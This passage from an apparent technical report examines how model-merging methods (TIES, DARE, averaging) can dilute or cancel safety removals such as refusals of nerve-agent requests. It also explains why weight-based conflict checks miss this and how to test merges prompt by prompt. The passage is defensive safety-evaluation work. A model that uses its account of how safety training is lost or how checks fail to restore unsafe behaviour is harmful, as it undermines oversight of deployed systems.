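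There is also some evidence that first-order effects do more damage than cross terms in ordinary merging. *AdaRank* (2025) splits deltas into components, applies the same expansion to pairs of them and measures each term. The first-order term dominated the change in loss, so most of the damage came from one task's delta moving the weights in a direction that raised another task's loss. But that result concerns merging skills, and when two teams train against the same behaviour, their deltas should mostly move the score the same way to first order. The curvature terms should then account for a larger share of whatever goes wrong.

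Merging works better when the deltas are small, because halving both deltas halves the linear terms but cuts the cross term to a quarter. *Model Merging* (2026) similarly argues that deltas from short fine-tuning are approximately negative gradients, so they stay close to the regime where addition works, while longer training adds curvature that makes them interfere. However, a delta still has to be large enough to remove the behaviour.

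### TIES

More elaborate recipes choose what to do separately for every weight. TIES, the method of Yadav and colleagues, has three steps (the name stands for "trim, elect sign and merge"):

1. Trim: in each delta, keep the largest entries, ignoring sign, and reset the rest to zero. The default is to keep the top 20%.
2. Elect signs: for each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes across the branches, and choose the sign with the larger total.
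3. Merge: for each weight, average only the changes that have the chosen sign, leaving out zeros.

The method multiplies the result by a coefficient, 1 by default, and adds it to the ancestor's weights. The table shows how the last two steps affect entries where a negative change reduces the unsafe score, assuming every nonzero entry survived trimming.

| Branch 1's change | Branch 2's change | Average | Sum | TIES |
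|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | −2.5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| −6 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −6 |
| −3 | +5 | +1 | +2 | +5 |

In the first two rows, TIES looks good for safety because it applies a shared change once and a lone change in full, which no fixed pair of coefficients can do. In the bottom row, however, branch 2's change is larger and has the opposite sign, so it determines the sign of the merged change, and TIES discards branch 1's contribution to the removal. The merged weight ends up further in the unsafe direction than under either simple rule.

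Trimming can do more damage. Suppose branch 1's delta has ten entries. Two large ones, +5 and −4, carry a coding skill. The other eight carry the removal. Each is −0.75 and lowers the unsafe score by 0.75, so together they take the score from 4 to −2, as in the linear model. Trimming to the largest 20% of entries by magnitude keeps +5 and −4 and sets the other eight to zero, which preserves the coding skill but returns the unsafe score to 4.

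If branch 2's delta has the same layout, both removals are lost before merging begins, and the merged model is as unsafe as the ancestor. This happens even in a linear model, where every ordinary average would have been safe. The proof does not cover TIES because it assumes one coefficient per branch, while TIES in effect gives each weight its own. In this example, the eight weights that matter get a coefficient of zero.

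Yadav and colleagues had good reason to trim, because keeping the top 20% of entries worked about as well as keeping all of them across eleven tasks. But they measured performance on the tasks themselves, and the ten-entry delta would also score perfectly on that measure after trimming.

A proof by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, also supports trimming. They analyse a single-layer transformer trained to classify inputs by one telltale pattern. They prove that, in one of its weight matrices, the delta has large rows, which respond to the pattern, and much smaller rows, which can be deleted without harm. But each of their deltas has a single job, whereas the ten-entry delta has two, and the bigger job takes up the whole quota of entries that trimming keeps. So trimming is most dangerous when a branch mainly learned something else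 and had only light safety training at the end, and least dangerous when the removal was the branch's only purpose. Whether real removals sit in small entries has to be tested by experiment.

### DARE

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced DARE, which thins out a delta at random. It has two steps:

1. Drop: set each entry of the delta to zero with probability p, often 0.9 or higher.
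2. Rescale: multiply the surviving entries by 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when p = 0.9.

DARE keeps each delta entry δ with probability 1 − p and rescales it to δ/(1 − p), so its expected value is still δ. The expected output of a linear layer is therefore also unchanged. Merging still requires averaging or adding the deltas, and averaging dilutes a lone removal just as much with DARE as without it.

DARE leaves the expected score unchanged, but a company ships only one random draw, and that draw can lose a removal that depends on a few entries. If DARE is applied with p = 0.9 to the ten-entry delta, each of the eight removal entries either vanishes or becomes −7.5. One survivor is enough to keep the model safe, since 4 − 7.5 = −3.5. But the chance that all eight vanish is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and then the score returns to 4, even though the average over many draws is still −2.

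If the same removal is spread over 8,000 entries of −0.00075 each, the expected score is again −2, but the standard deviation falls from about 6.4 to 0.2. The behaviour would then return only if the score landed ten standard deviations above its expected value. DARE is thus risky for a removal concentrated in a few entries and nearly harmless for one spread thinly over thousands. TIES puts the thinly spread removal at risk if larger entries crowd it out.

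*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) refines the explanation of why DARE works. It argues that the deletions must be random with respect to each entry multiplied by the corresponding gradient of the loss, which is roughly that entry's effect on the model. They do not have to be random with respect to the delta itself. The guarantee fails if a rule favours entries with one kind of effect over another. Trimming by size does this in the ten-entry delta, because all the entries that lower the unsafe score are small.

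The expectation argument also covers only one linear layer at a time, but a network has many layers with nonlinear steps between them. Yu and colleagues found that DARE works when the weight changes are tiny, typically within 0.002 for ordinary fine-tuning, and fails after further pre-training, when they reach about 0.03.

With a drop rate of p = 0.9, DARE leaves only one weight in a hundred with a change from both branches, which should reduce the kind of interference TIES was built for. It doesn't help when the branches flip signs in different layers, because their deltas shared no entries even before DARE dropped any.

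### When deltas combine additively

Much of the theory of merging tries to say when the troublesome interactions are absent. The best-known condition is that each delta affects only its own separate set of inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this weight disentanglement. On the inputs of task 1, adding task 2's delta then makes no difference:

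f(x; W₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂) = f(x; W₀ + λ₁Δ₁)

and likewise for task 2. On inputs that belong to neither task, the merged model behaves like the ancestor.

If only branch 1 removed the behaviour, a disentangled merge with λ₁ = 1 keeps the removal in full, whatever branch 2 learned. With λ₁ = ½, the merged model behaves as if it had only half of branch 1's delta, so even perfect disentanglement does not prevent dilution. The most popular theory of why merging works assumes that the branches' tasks have separate inputs. Two removals of the same behaviour share their inputs, so the theory does not cover reintroduction.

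Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far real models depart from the ideal, using CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. The error was small near the ancestor and grew when the coefficients went above 1. They showed that ordinary fine-tuning does not stay in the region where the network is approximately linear in its weights. Fine-tuning the network's linear approximation at the ancestor instead enforces linearity. When they added eight deltas to a small CLIP model, average accuracy was 76.5% with this method and 71.4% with ordinary fine-tuning.

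In theory, linearized fine-tuning would also settle whether removals survive merging. The unsafe score can be defined as the model's output for a first word of compliance minus its output for a first word of refusal. In a linearized model this score is exactly linear in the weights, so there is no cross term and the proof for linear models applies to every prompt on which both branches decline. However, *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method can double memory use and makes training two to three times slower.

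Liu and colleagues prove that disentanglement follows if different tasks rely on separate internal features of the model. They concede that this rarely holds in practice, and that shared features generally cause interference. To reduce the interference, they add a training penalty that makes the columns of each weight update perpendicular to one another, which also tends to make the deltas of different tasks perpendicular. With eight tasks on a large CLIP model, the penalty raised accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2%, about the same as eight separate specialist models.

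This probably does not carry over to two removals of the same behaviour, which will almost inevitably rely on the same features. The proofs also use a linear approximation that sets the cross term to zero, so they cannot rule out a cancellation. In the flipped-sign example, the two deltas are exactly perpendicular, yet the behaviour returns in full.

Li and colleagues keep the nonlinearity in their analysis and get a more encouraging result. They add the first task's delta in full and the second's with coefficient λ. Let α measure how similar the two telltale patterns are, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. If α is not negative, the merged model does well on both tasks as long as λ is at least 1 − α plus a small constant. Two removals of the same behaviour would have α close to 1, so λ can be small. If α is negative, as when one branch learned to decline and the other learned to comply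 with everything, they find no coefficient that works for both tasks.

One test of this used coloured digits, where the link between colour and odd or even numbers was either the same in both tasks or reversed between them. With the best coefficient, the merged model scored 95.6% and 92.5% on the two tasks when the link was the same, and 79.5% and 62.5% when it was reversed.

Another of their theorems concerns a new task whose pattern is partly a blend of patterns the branches have learned, which is a fair model of a dangerous request that neither team trained on. The theorem's guarantee that the merged model will handle the new task requires the coefficients, each multiplied by the similarity between its branch's task and the new one, to add up to more than 1. A weighted average can never meet this condition, because its coefficients sum to exactly 1 and no similarity exceeds 1. The condition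 is sufficient but not necessary, so an average may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Two branches have linear mode connectivity when there is no loss barrier on the line between them. If someone measured the unsafe score along that line and found no barrier, every average of the branches would be safe by definition. Researchers usually measure the loss on ordinary tasks instead, and *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) shows that even on those tasks, averages can land on high-loss barriers when the merging method ignores curvature. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) assumes that there is no barrier and still proves that the merged model's internal activations must differ from the branches' by at least a certain amount. That minimum depends on how far apart the branches' own activations are. The model's internal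 activations can therefore change a lot even when the loss curve is flat.

Song and Zheng cite a finding that a low-loss straight line between two models implies that they work by similar mechanisms, and that models relying on very different features have no such line between them. By that reasoning, merging a branch that learned to decline with one that unlearned the knowledge would be riskier than merging two branches that learned to decline in the same way.

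Cheng and Amiri's experiments support this. They connected pairs of models that had unlearned the same data and measured how much worse forgetting got along the path than at the worse of its two ends. The peak averaged 3.0 when the models differed only in their random seeds, 8.8 when only one had seen its training examples in a planned order, and 8.1 when they used different kinds of optimizer. Models from two teams working separately are more likely to resemble the mismatched pairs. Cheng and Amiri also trained some of the paths to curve around barriers, so a plain average could do worse than these figures suggest. Peaks were lower in larger models and when there was more data to forget, falling from 18.1 to zero across the range they tried, but the smoother paths tended to connect models that had not unlearned very well.

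## What conflict checks on weights can and cannot detect

When two programmers edit the same line, Git stops the merge until a person resolves the conflict. Researchers have built similar checks for weights, which an engineer can run before trying out the merged model. Some report which layers both branches changed, and others compute a number from the two branches' weight deltas.

### Version control for models

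Most tools for storing models treat the file of weights as one block of data, so they can report only that two versions differ. Kandpal and colleagues designed Git-Theta to split the file into parameter groups, such as one weight matrix or one list of biases, and compare the groups by hash, a short code computed from each group's values. Different machines round numbers slightly differently, which would change an ordinary hash, so Git-Theta uses one that usually gives nearly identical values the same code.

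Git-Theta skips the groups that match. Where both branches changed a group, it lets the user choose from a menu of the current branch's version, the other branch's version, the ancestor's version, or the average of the two branches. Picking the same branch for every group produces that branch, with its removal intact. Picking the ancestor every time discards both removals and brings back the nerve-agent answers. Averaging, or choosing differently for different groups, produces a model that nobody has tested.

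Hao, Mendoza and colleagues (2023), in *MGit*, went a step further and asked whether edits to different layers could affect each other. MGit's merge command takes the two branches and their closest common ancestor, lists the layers that each branch changed, and follows a decision tree:

1. If both branches changed the same layer, it reports a conflict, and a person has to merge by hand.
2. If they changed different layers but some of those layers depend on each other, it reports a possible conflict and calls for tests.
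3. If neither applies, it merges automatically.

Two layers depend on each other if one eventually receives the other's output, or if some later layer receives the output of both.

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, this definition covers every pair of layers. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and each block passes its results to all later blocks, so any two layers in different blocks meet the first condition. Two matrices that work side by side within a block, such as those that compute attention queries and keys, meet the second because a later step combines their outputs. MGit can therefore report "no conflict" for a transformer with a single output only if one branch changed nothing. It could also report "no conflict" for a network with separate output layers for separate tasks, if each branch changed only its own output layer.

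Full fine-tuning changes every layer, so MGit always reports a conflict. It also reports one for adapters if both teams attach them to the same matrices. If one team adapts only the attention matrices and the other only the feed-forward ones, MGit reports a possible conflict. The result depends on which matrices the teams changed, whatever behaviour they trained, so it is nearly useless for deciding which merges to worry about. MGit is still cautious. In the flipped-sign example, where each branch changed a different weight in a chain and adding the changes together restored the behaviour, MGit would indicate that tests are needed. Git-Theta would find no group that both branches had changed.

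These systems have had few successors. *Model Merging*, from May 2026, still gives Git-Theta as its example of version control for weights. The closest thing to a newer system comes from Gillespie (2026), in *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging*, and it addresses a different kind of conflict: several sites merge the same models in different orders and end up with different results. Averaging a with b and then averaging the result with c gives

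(a + b + 2c)/4

while starting with b and c gives

(2a + b + c)/4

If only branch a removed the nerve-agent answers, the merge keeps a quarter of branch a's delta in one order and half in the other. On small test matrices, 25 of the 26 merging methods that Gillespie tried depended on the grouping in this way. Gillespie's system avoids the problem by sharing the full set of contributed models and having every site merge all of them in the same fixed order.

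"Conflict-free" here means only that every site gets the same model, and Gillespie states that the system does not evaluate how that model performs. Under one of the system's rules, if one site withdraws a model while another is adding it, the model stays in the merge. Gillespie notes that this is a problem if the first site withdrew the model because it was poisoned.

### Signs, cosines and subspaces

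Since fully fine-tuned branches overlap in every layer, a more useful measure would show how strongly their changes oppose each other. Suppose a layer has four weights, and the two deltas are

Δ₁ = (4, −1, 1, 1) and Δ₂ = (3, 1, −1, −1)

The simplest measure is the share of weights that the branches moved in opposite directions:

sign conflict = (number of weights where Δ₁ and Δ₂ have opposite signs) / (number of weights) = 3/4

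TIES tries to resolve conflicts of this kind. Two deltas with no relation to each other would conflict on about half of their weights.

Cosine similarity measures whether the deltas point in the same direction overall. It is 1 if they do, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite:

cos = (Δ₁·Δ₂) / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖) = (12 − 1 − 1 − 1) / (√19 · √12) ≈ 0.60

The deltas mostly agree even though three quarters of their signs conflict, because both branches made their largest change to the same weight in the same direction.

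Subspace overlap treats a layer's delta as a matrix and looks at which directions in the layer's input it responds to most. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, ranks these directions by strength. If the columns of V₁ and V₂ are the r strongest directions of each delta, all of length 1 and perpendicular within each matrix, then

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of V₁ᵀV₂) / r

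The overlap is the mean squared cosine between the two subspaces, and it runs from 0 to 1. With r = 1 and directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), V₁ᵀV₂ is 0.6, so the overlap is 0.6² = 0.36.

Overlap can be high even when cosine similarity is zero. Suppose branch 1 changes only the weight from input 1 to output 1, and branch 2 changes only the weight from input 1 to output 2. The deltas have no nonzero entries in common, so their cosine is 0, but both act only on input 1, so their overlap is 1.

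*Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) reports both measures for a CLIP image model fine-tuned on eight datasets. The average overlap was 0.179, about ten times the 0.018 expected for random subspaces, but the average cosine was only 0.083. The most similar pair, handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, had an overlap of 0.338 and a cosine of 0.214, so even their deltas were much closer to perpendicular than to identical. Two removals of the same behaviour would probably be more like this pair than like two unrelated skills.

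### How well the measures predict a bad merge

Individually, these measures predict merged accuracy poorly. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five methods, and compared the merged models' accuracy with 28 measures computed before merging. Depending on the method, the correlation with merged accuracy ranged from −0.001 to 0.082 for cosine similarity and from −0.068 to 0.064 for the overlap of the ten strongest input directions. For the overlap of the weakest directions, it was 0.28 when models were merged with TIES but near zero with plain averaging.

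A weighted combination of all 28 measures had average correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 with accuracy on tasks left out of the fitting, which corresponds to roughly 20% to 50% of the variation in accuracy. The most useful measures were based on gradients, which require running the models on sample data from each task. A check for unsafe behaviour would need sample data that includes dangerous requests.

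Results for language models are similar. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* found that sign conflicts and cosine similarity barely correlated with the performance lost in merging, whereas differences between the models' internal activations correlated strongly. The choice of tasks mattered much more than the choice of merging method. Merging eight fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced accuracy on a pronoun-resolution task from 78.9% to 19.7% with averaging and to 16.9% with TIES, so resolving the sign conflicts did not help. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant gains from TIES, but consistent gains from task arithmetic.

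Deltas can also conflict heavily and still merge well. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the specialists' deltas agreed in sign on 51.9% of the weights they shared, about what chance would give, and their cosine similarities were 0.06 to 0.10. But the merged models performed about as well as models trained on all the tasks together.

The best results for a check on weights alone come from *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026), which measures interference as the variance of the branches' changes to each weight (the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean). In the four-weight example, the first weight's changes are 4 and 3, so its variance is 12.5 − 12.25 = 0.25. The other three weights each have a variance of 1, so the average is about 0.81. If both branches' changes were a hundred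 times smaller, the sign conflict and the cosine would stay the same, but the variance would be 10,000 times smaller. Tiny disagreements do little damage, so this sensitivity to size probably explains much of the variance measure's advantage.

For K branches, the score is

c · √(average variance / K)

where c is the number by which the recipe multiplies the averaged delta. Among 22 merges, a threshold on this score flagged five of the seven that went badly wrong and none of the 15 harmless ones. Lee and colleagues then fixed the threshold, predicted the outcomes of 14 more merges in advance and got 12 right. Statistics of sign conflict pointed the wrong way.

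This is an advance for anyone merging skills, but the definition of "harmless" is a problem for safety. Lee and colleagues call a merge destructive if it scores far below the ancestor on ordinary benchmarks, and harmless if it scores close to the ancestor or better. In the nerve-agent case, a merge that restored the ancestor exactly would count as harmless, even though the ancestor gives the dangerous answers.

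The same goes for their repair method, PRISM, which averages the deltas and then sets the smaller changes to zero. In a merge of a maths model and a coding model, it raised accuracy on school maths problems from 22.0% with plain averaging to 81.4%. But it would erase a removal of unsafe behaviour that consists of many small changes, much as trimming does in TIES. By default it also leaves the attention matrices at the ancestor's values, so any part of the removal in those matrices is lost. The benchmarks would not reveal either loss, because they test maths, knowledge and common sense, not refusals.

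*Will it Merge?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the deltas contain enough information. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues trained hundreds of adapters, each to correct one factual error in a language model, and merged each with random selections of the others. The size of an adapter's delta and the strength of its main direction hardly correlated with whether the correction survived (0.10 and 0.09). The best predictor was how close the original model had been to the right answer. If this carries over to safety, removals may be unusually fragile, because they train the model against something the original model does readily. Measuring how readily it does so requires running the original model.

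Measuring interference in a model's outputs isn't a reliable substitute either. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that one such measure had a correlation of 0.39 with lost performance across all the merges tested, but −0.32 among merges of six tasks.

### Does low overlap make a merge safe?

Many merging methods assume that perpendicular deltas do not interfere with each other. *LoRI* (2025), which trains nearly perpendicular adapters, concludes that the expected interference between them is negligible. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) provides some evidence for this view by showing that the average accuracy of merged models rose as the researchers made existing adapters more perpendicular.

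Other results conflict with this. In Zhou and colleagues' combined predictor, more overlap between the strongest input directions predicted better merges for all five methods. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly with image generators in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*. They trained an adapter for each of 30 objects and merged every pair, using random masks to make the two adapters' outputs exactly perpendicular. The merged models were no better at showing both objects. Viewers preferred plain addition in 81.3% of comparisons, mainly because the masks reduced image quality. They were split almost evenly between the perpendicular merges and merges using masks that did not enforce perpendicularity.

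The likely reason is that interference depends on the inputs. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) starts from what happens when branch 2's adapter, B₂A₂, is present while the model works on branch 1's task. If the rows of H₁ are the layer's inputs for that task, the adapter adds

B₂A₂H₁ᵀ

to the layer's output. Branch 1's delta does not appear in this expression, so the angle between the two deltas cannot determine its size. It is zero for every possible B₂ only if A₂ ignores all the inputs in H₁, and in the language model tested, real inputs were typically too varied for that. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) adds that conflict may be worse when tasks have similar inputs, as two removals of the same behaviour do.

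A small overlap can also do a lot of damage if it lies in a sensitive direction. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, model a safety behaviour as depending on a few directions in which the loss curves sharply. Moving the weights a distance p along a direction with curvature λ increases the loss by about

½λp²

If a delta has length 1 and a cosine of just 0.01 with a safety direction whose curvature is 10,000, the damage along that direction is ½ · 10,000 · 0.01² = 0.5. If nearly all of the delta lies along another direction with a curvature of 0.1, the damage there is about 0.05. The safety direction contributes about ten times as much damage even though the delta is nearly perpendicular to it. A plain cosine check would miss this because it doesn't account for curvature.

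Springer and colleagues say that perpendicularity to the safety directions offers "false reassurance". Their main theorem shows that, under certain conditions, further fine-tuning that starts perpendicular to these directions will curve into them. A merge moves the weights in one jump, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but the formula for the damage does as long as the jump is small. Experiments in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) support the wider point, since fine-tuning on harmless data damaged safety to a comparable degree even without the examples whose gradients conflict most with safety.

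### Identical deltas with opposite outcomes

The toy merges below show why no statistic computed from the deltas can determine whether a removal survives. In each row, the ancestor shows the behaviour, both branches have removed it, and the merge adds both deltas in full. In the first two rows, the ancestor has a = b = 1 and the behaviour appears when the score is above 0.2. In the last two, the ancestor has w = 2 and the behaviour appears above 1.

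| Deltas | Unsafe score | MGit | Sign conflict | Cosine | Variance | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) and (0, −2) | a · b | possible conflict | 0 | 0 | 1 | behaviour returns |
| (−2, 0) and (0, −2) | a + b | possible conflict | 0 | 0 | 1 | stays removed |
| −2 and −2 | w² | conflict | 0 | 1 | 0 | behaviour returns |
| −2 and −2 | w | conflict | 0 | 1 | 0 | stays removed |

The first two rows have the same ancestor and the same deltas, so any measure of the deltas gives the same result for both, yet the behaviour returns in only one. The same is true of the last two rows. The rows in each pair differ in how the network uses its weights.

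Even the variance score misses the case in the third row. As Lee and colleagues point out, identical deltas have zero interference however large they are, but adding two identical removals can overshoot. None of these measures reliably detects dilution either. An engineer can tell from the recipe how much it scales down a lone removal, but not whether what remains is enough.

Checks on weights are better at catching bookkeeping errors. Matching hashes can confirm that two branches share an ancestor, which matters because people do merge adapters trained on the wrong ancestor. The variance score can also indicate a merge so destructive that the model loses its ordinary skills.

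A model's weights and architecture together determine what it will do, but for a network with billions of weights, the practical way to find out is to test its behaviour by running it on prompts. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Git-Theta, where even a change too small for the hash to register could alter the model's predictions, and ruling this out could require running the model on every input it might receive.

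## Testing a merge against its ancestor and both branches

To apply the three-way rule to a model's answers, a tester gives the same prompt to the ancestor, both branches and the merged model, then labels the four replies. For a harmful prompt that the ancestor answered, the rule gives these results:

| Branch 1 | Branch 2 | What the merged model should do |
|---|---|---|
| refuses | refuses | refuse |
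| refuses | answers | refuse |
| answers | refuses | refuse |
| answers | answers | answer, since neither branch removed anything |
| refuses | gives safety advice only | a person decides |

The last row needs at least three labels. With only two, branches that both change the ancestor's label must change it to the same one, so they can't conflict. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) uses three: "refuse", "partial" and "comply".

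SAM makes the same kind of comparison for Java code. MGit, by Hao and colleagues, supports part of this process for models. It lets users register a test for one model, or for every model of a type, and run it on all versions, but the tester still has to compare the results prompt by prompt.

### A merge that looks safer than its branches

Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmful prompts that the ancestor answered, and gets these (invented) results:

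| Which branches refuse | Prompts | Merged model answers | Removals undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 900 | 27 | 27 |
| Only branch 1 | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Only branch 2 | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 20 | 12 | none |
| Total | 1,000 | 55 | 43 |

Each branch answers 60 prompts, of which 40 are refused only by the other branch and 20 are refused by neither. The merged model answers 27 prompts that both branches had learned to refuse, but it answers only 55 in total, so it looks slightly safer on average than either branch.

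Compared with branch 1, the merged model gained 40 refusals (32 from branch 2 and 8 that neither branch had) and lost 35. The average shows only the net gain of 5. A merge that followed the rule would have answered 20 prompts.

The 27 cases are reintroductions. The other 16 are removals that only one branch made, and dilution is the most likely cause of their failure. Keeping the two counts separate is useful because the failures may need different repairs. Larger coefficients could restore a diluted removal, but they would make the problem worse if two removals cancel each other, as happened with the flipped signs.

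### Research on regressions between model versions

The nearest established practice comes from researchers who study model updates, who call an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that flip this way. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) instead divides the number of negative flips by the number of items the old model got right.

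If refusing is the right answer and the merged model counts as an update of branch 1, the example has 35 negative flips. That is a rate of 3.5% by the older definition and 3.7% (35/940) by Sheng and Lu's. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds negative flip impact, the share of the new model's errors that are regressions. Here it is 35/55, so branch 1 refused nearly two thirds of the prompts that the merged model answers.

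*MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) in updates whose overall gain was small. If the same holds for merges, a total score close to the branches' scores is weak evidence that the merged model has few negative flips.

These measures compare two versions at a time, which is not quite enough for a merge. The merged model has 35 negative flips against each branch, but those counts fit any number of reintroductions from 0 to 35. To find the 27 reintroductions, the tester has to compare the versions' results on each prompt.

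Predicting which answers a change will break would save testers a lot of work. Sheng and Lu tried this on six pairs of successive open models, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its output probabilities had shifted. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while measures of the shift helped more often on code and harder maths. Sheng and Lu did not study merging, and nothing in their results suggests that a tester could safely skip prompts.

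Programmers guard against regressions by rerunning old tests after every change. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), which extended the study of negative flips to language tasks, argued that the usual software methods do not carry over to neural networks because nobody can split a network into functional parts and test each one. Developers can still rerun a fixed set of prompts. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes doing so whenever the model changes, and checking for weakened refusals, among other problems. A company could also set a limit in advance, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does by capping the negative flip rate while training a model to abstain. For a merge, the natural limit is on reintroductions, since a cap on total unsafe answers would allow the 27 reintroductions.

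### Sample sizes

The 27 answers are 3.0% of 900 prompts. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 · √(0.03 · 0.97 / 900) ≈ 1.1 points

so the true rate for prompts of this kind is probably between 1.9% and 4.1%.

If the merged model had refused all 900 prompts, its true rate of answering such prompts could still be above zero. A model that answers a share p of them would refuse all 900 with probability (1 − p)⁹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/900, or 0.33%. This follows the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. At a rate of 0.33%, a model would answer about 330 of every 100,000 such prompts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts without a failure.

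The totals are much less informative. The merged model and branch 1 differ on 75 prompts, 40 in one direction and 35 in the other, so the margin on the difference of 5 is about 1.96 · √75 ≈ 17. An ordinary significance test would find no difference, and an engineer might conclude that the merge had left safety unchanged. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, warns against this inference, because a small test can miss a real difference. To show that two models' totals agree to within a margin m, Singh requires about

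n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · d / m²

prompts, where d is the share on which the models differ. The formula gives an 80% chance of passing if the true totals are equal. With d = 7.5% and a margin of one point, that is about 4,600 prompts. Even then, the test would establish only that gains and losses balance.

### Subtracting noise

A language model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Some of the 27 answers may therefore be due to chance. A branch that refuses a prompt nine times in ten will probably be recorded as refusing it, and a merged model with the same refusal rate would still answer that prompt one time in ten.

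The remedy is to rerun the branches on the same 900 prompts. Suppose branch 1 now answers 9 of them and branch 2 answers 7. Based on the worse branch, noise accounts for about 9 of the merged model's 27 answers. That leaves 18, or 2.0%, with a margin of about 1.96 · √(27 + 9) ≈ 12 prompts. The rerun has to use the same prompts because they were selected only for being refused once by both branches, and some of those refusals were luck. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures a similar noise floor for compressed models by rerunning the uncompressed model under slightly different conditions and counting how many decisions change.

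This noise is large enough to matter. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt five times at each temperature. At temperature 1.0, 13% to 24% of the prompts got more than one label, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely word, 5% to 12% still did. Rounding differences in the hardware probably cause part of this, and the automatic judge that assigned the labels causes some of the rest. One model gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled those replies inconsistently for 9 of the prompts.

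Running each prompt more times makes its label more reliable. At temperature 1.0, a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five runs for 90.3% of prompts, and three runs matched it for 94.8%. But a majority label understates the risk from dangerous requests, because a user who is refused can ask again. Among prompts that a model answered at least once in Larsen's 20 runs, the median expected number of tries to get an answer was two. It is therefore better to compare how often each model answers. If both branches answer a prompt in none of ten runs and the merged model answers in three, the merge has partly undone the removal, although the majority label is "refuses" for all three models.

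A single run can miss many of the changes between two versions of a model. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of Meta's Llama model 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. A single run at temperature 0 showed changes on 329 questions, but 83 of those changes were within the noise. It also missed 179 of the 425 changes found in the ten runs. Some of the 425 are probably noise as well, since a shift of two answers in ten counted as a change, and a question that a model gets right half the time can easily shift that far by chance.

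Da Silva and colleagues handled noise in SAM by running each test three times and discarding any whose result varied. That is sensible for Java, but discarding unstable prompts is a bad idea here because they are the ones the branches only just refuse, where a merge probably does the most damage.

### Errors of automatic judges

Running 1,000 prompts ten times each on four models produces 40,000 replies. Reading them all would take too long, so testers usually have another language model label them.

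Such judges are fairly good at telling a refusal from an answer. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge matched the human label on 95 of 100 replies. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared three methods with human labels on 200 replies:

| Method | Labels correct | Refusals missed (of 94) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 94.0% | 10 |
| A model fine-tuned to judge refusals | 90.0% | 7 |
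| Search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" | 77.5% | 41 |

The phrase search mostly missed refusals in indirect language. If merging changes how a model words its refusals, this method could wrongly show that unsafe behaviour has returned.

Unfortunately, even 95% accuracy is too low for this test. A judge that mistakes 5% of refusals for answers would report 45 answers among 900 perfect refusals, more than the 27 in the example. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for such errors with the relation

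observed rate = f + (t − f) · true rate

where f is the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags and t is the share of bad replies that it catches. If f is 2% and t is 90%, an observed 3.0% implies a true rate of (3.0 − 2.0)/0.88, or about 1.1%. That is 10 prompts instead of 27.

Estimating f and t requires people to label replies. An f of 2% measured on 100 refusals has a margin of almost 3 points, which is larger than the rate itself. If there are only a few dozen suspected reintroductions, it is simpler for a person to read them all. That person should also read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, because judges can miss harmful answers. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge missed 26 among 270 replies. If someone reads 300 of the 873 passed replies and finds no answers, the rule of three limits the missed share to about 1%, or roughly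 9 more reintroductions.

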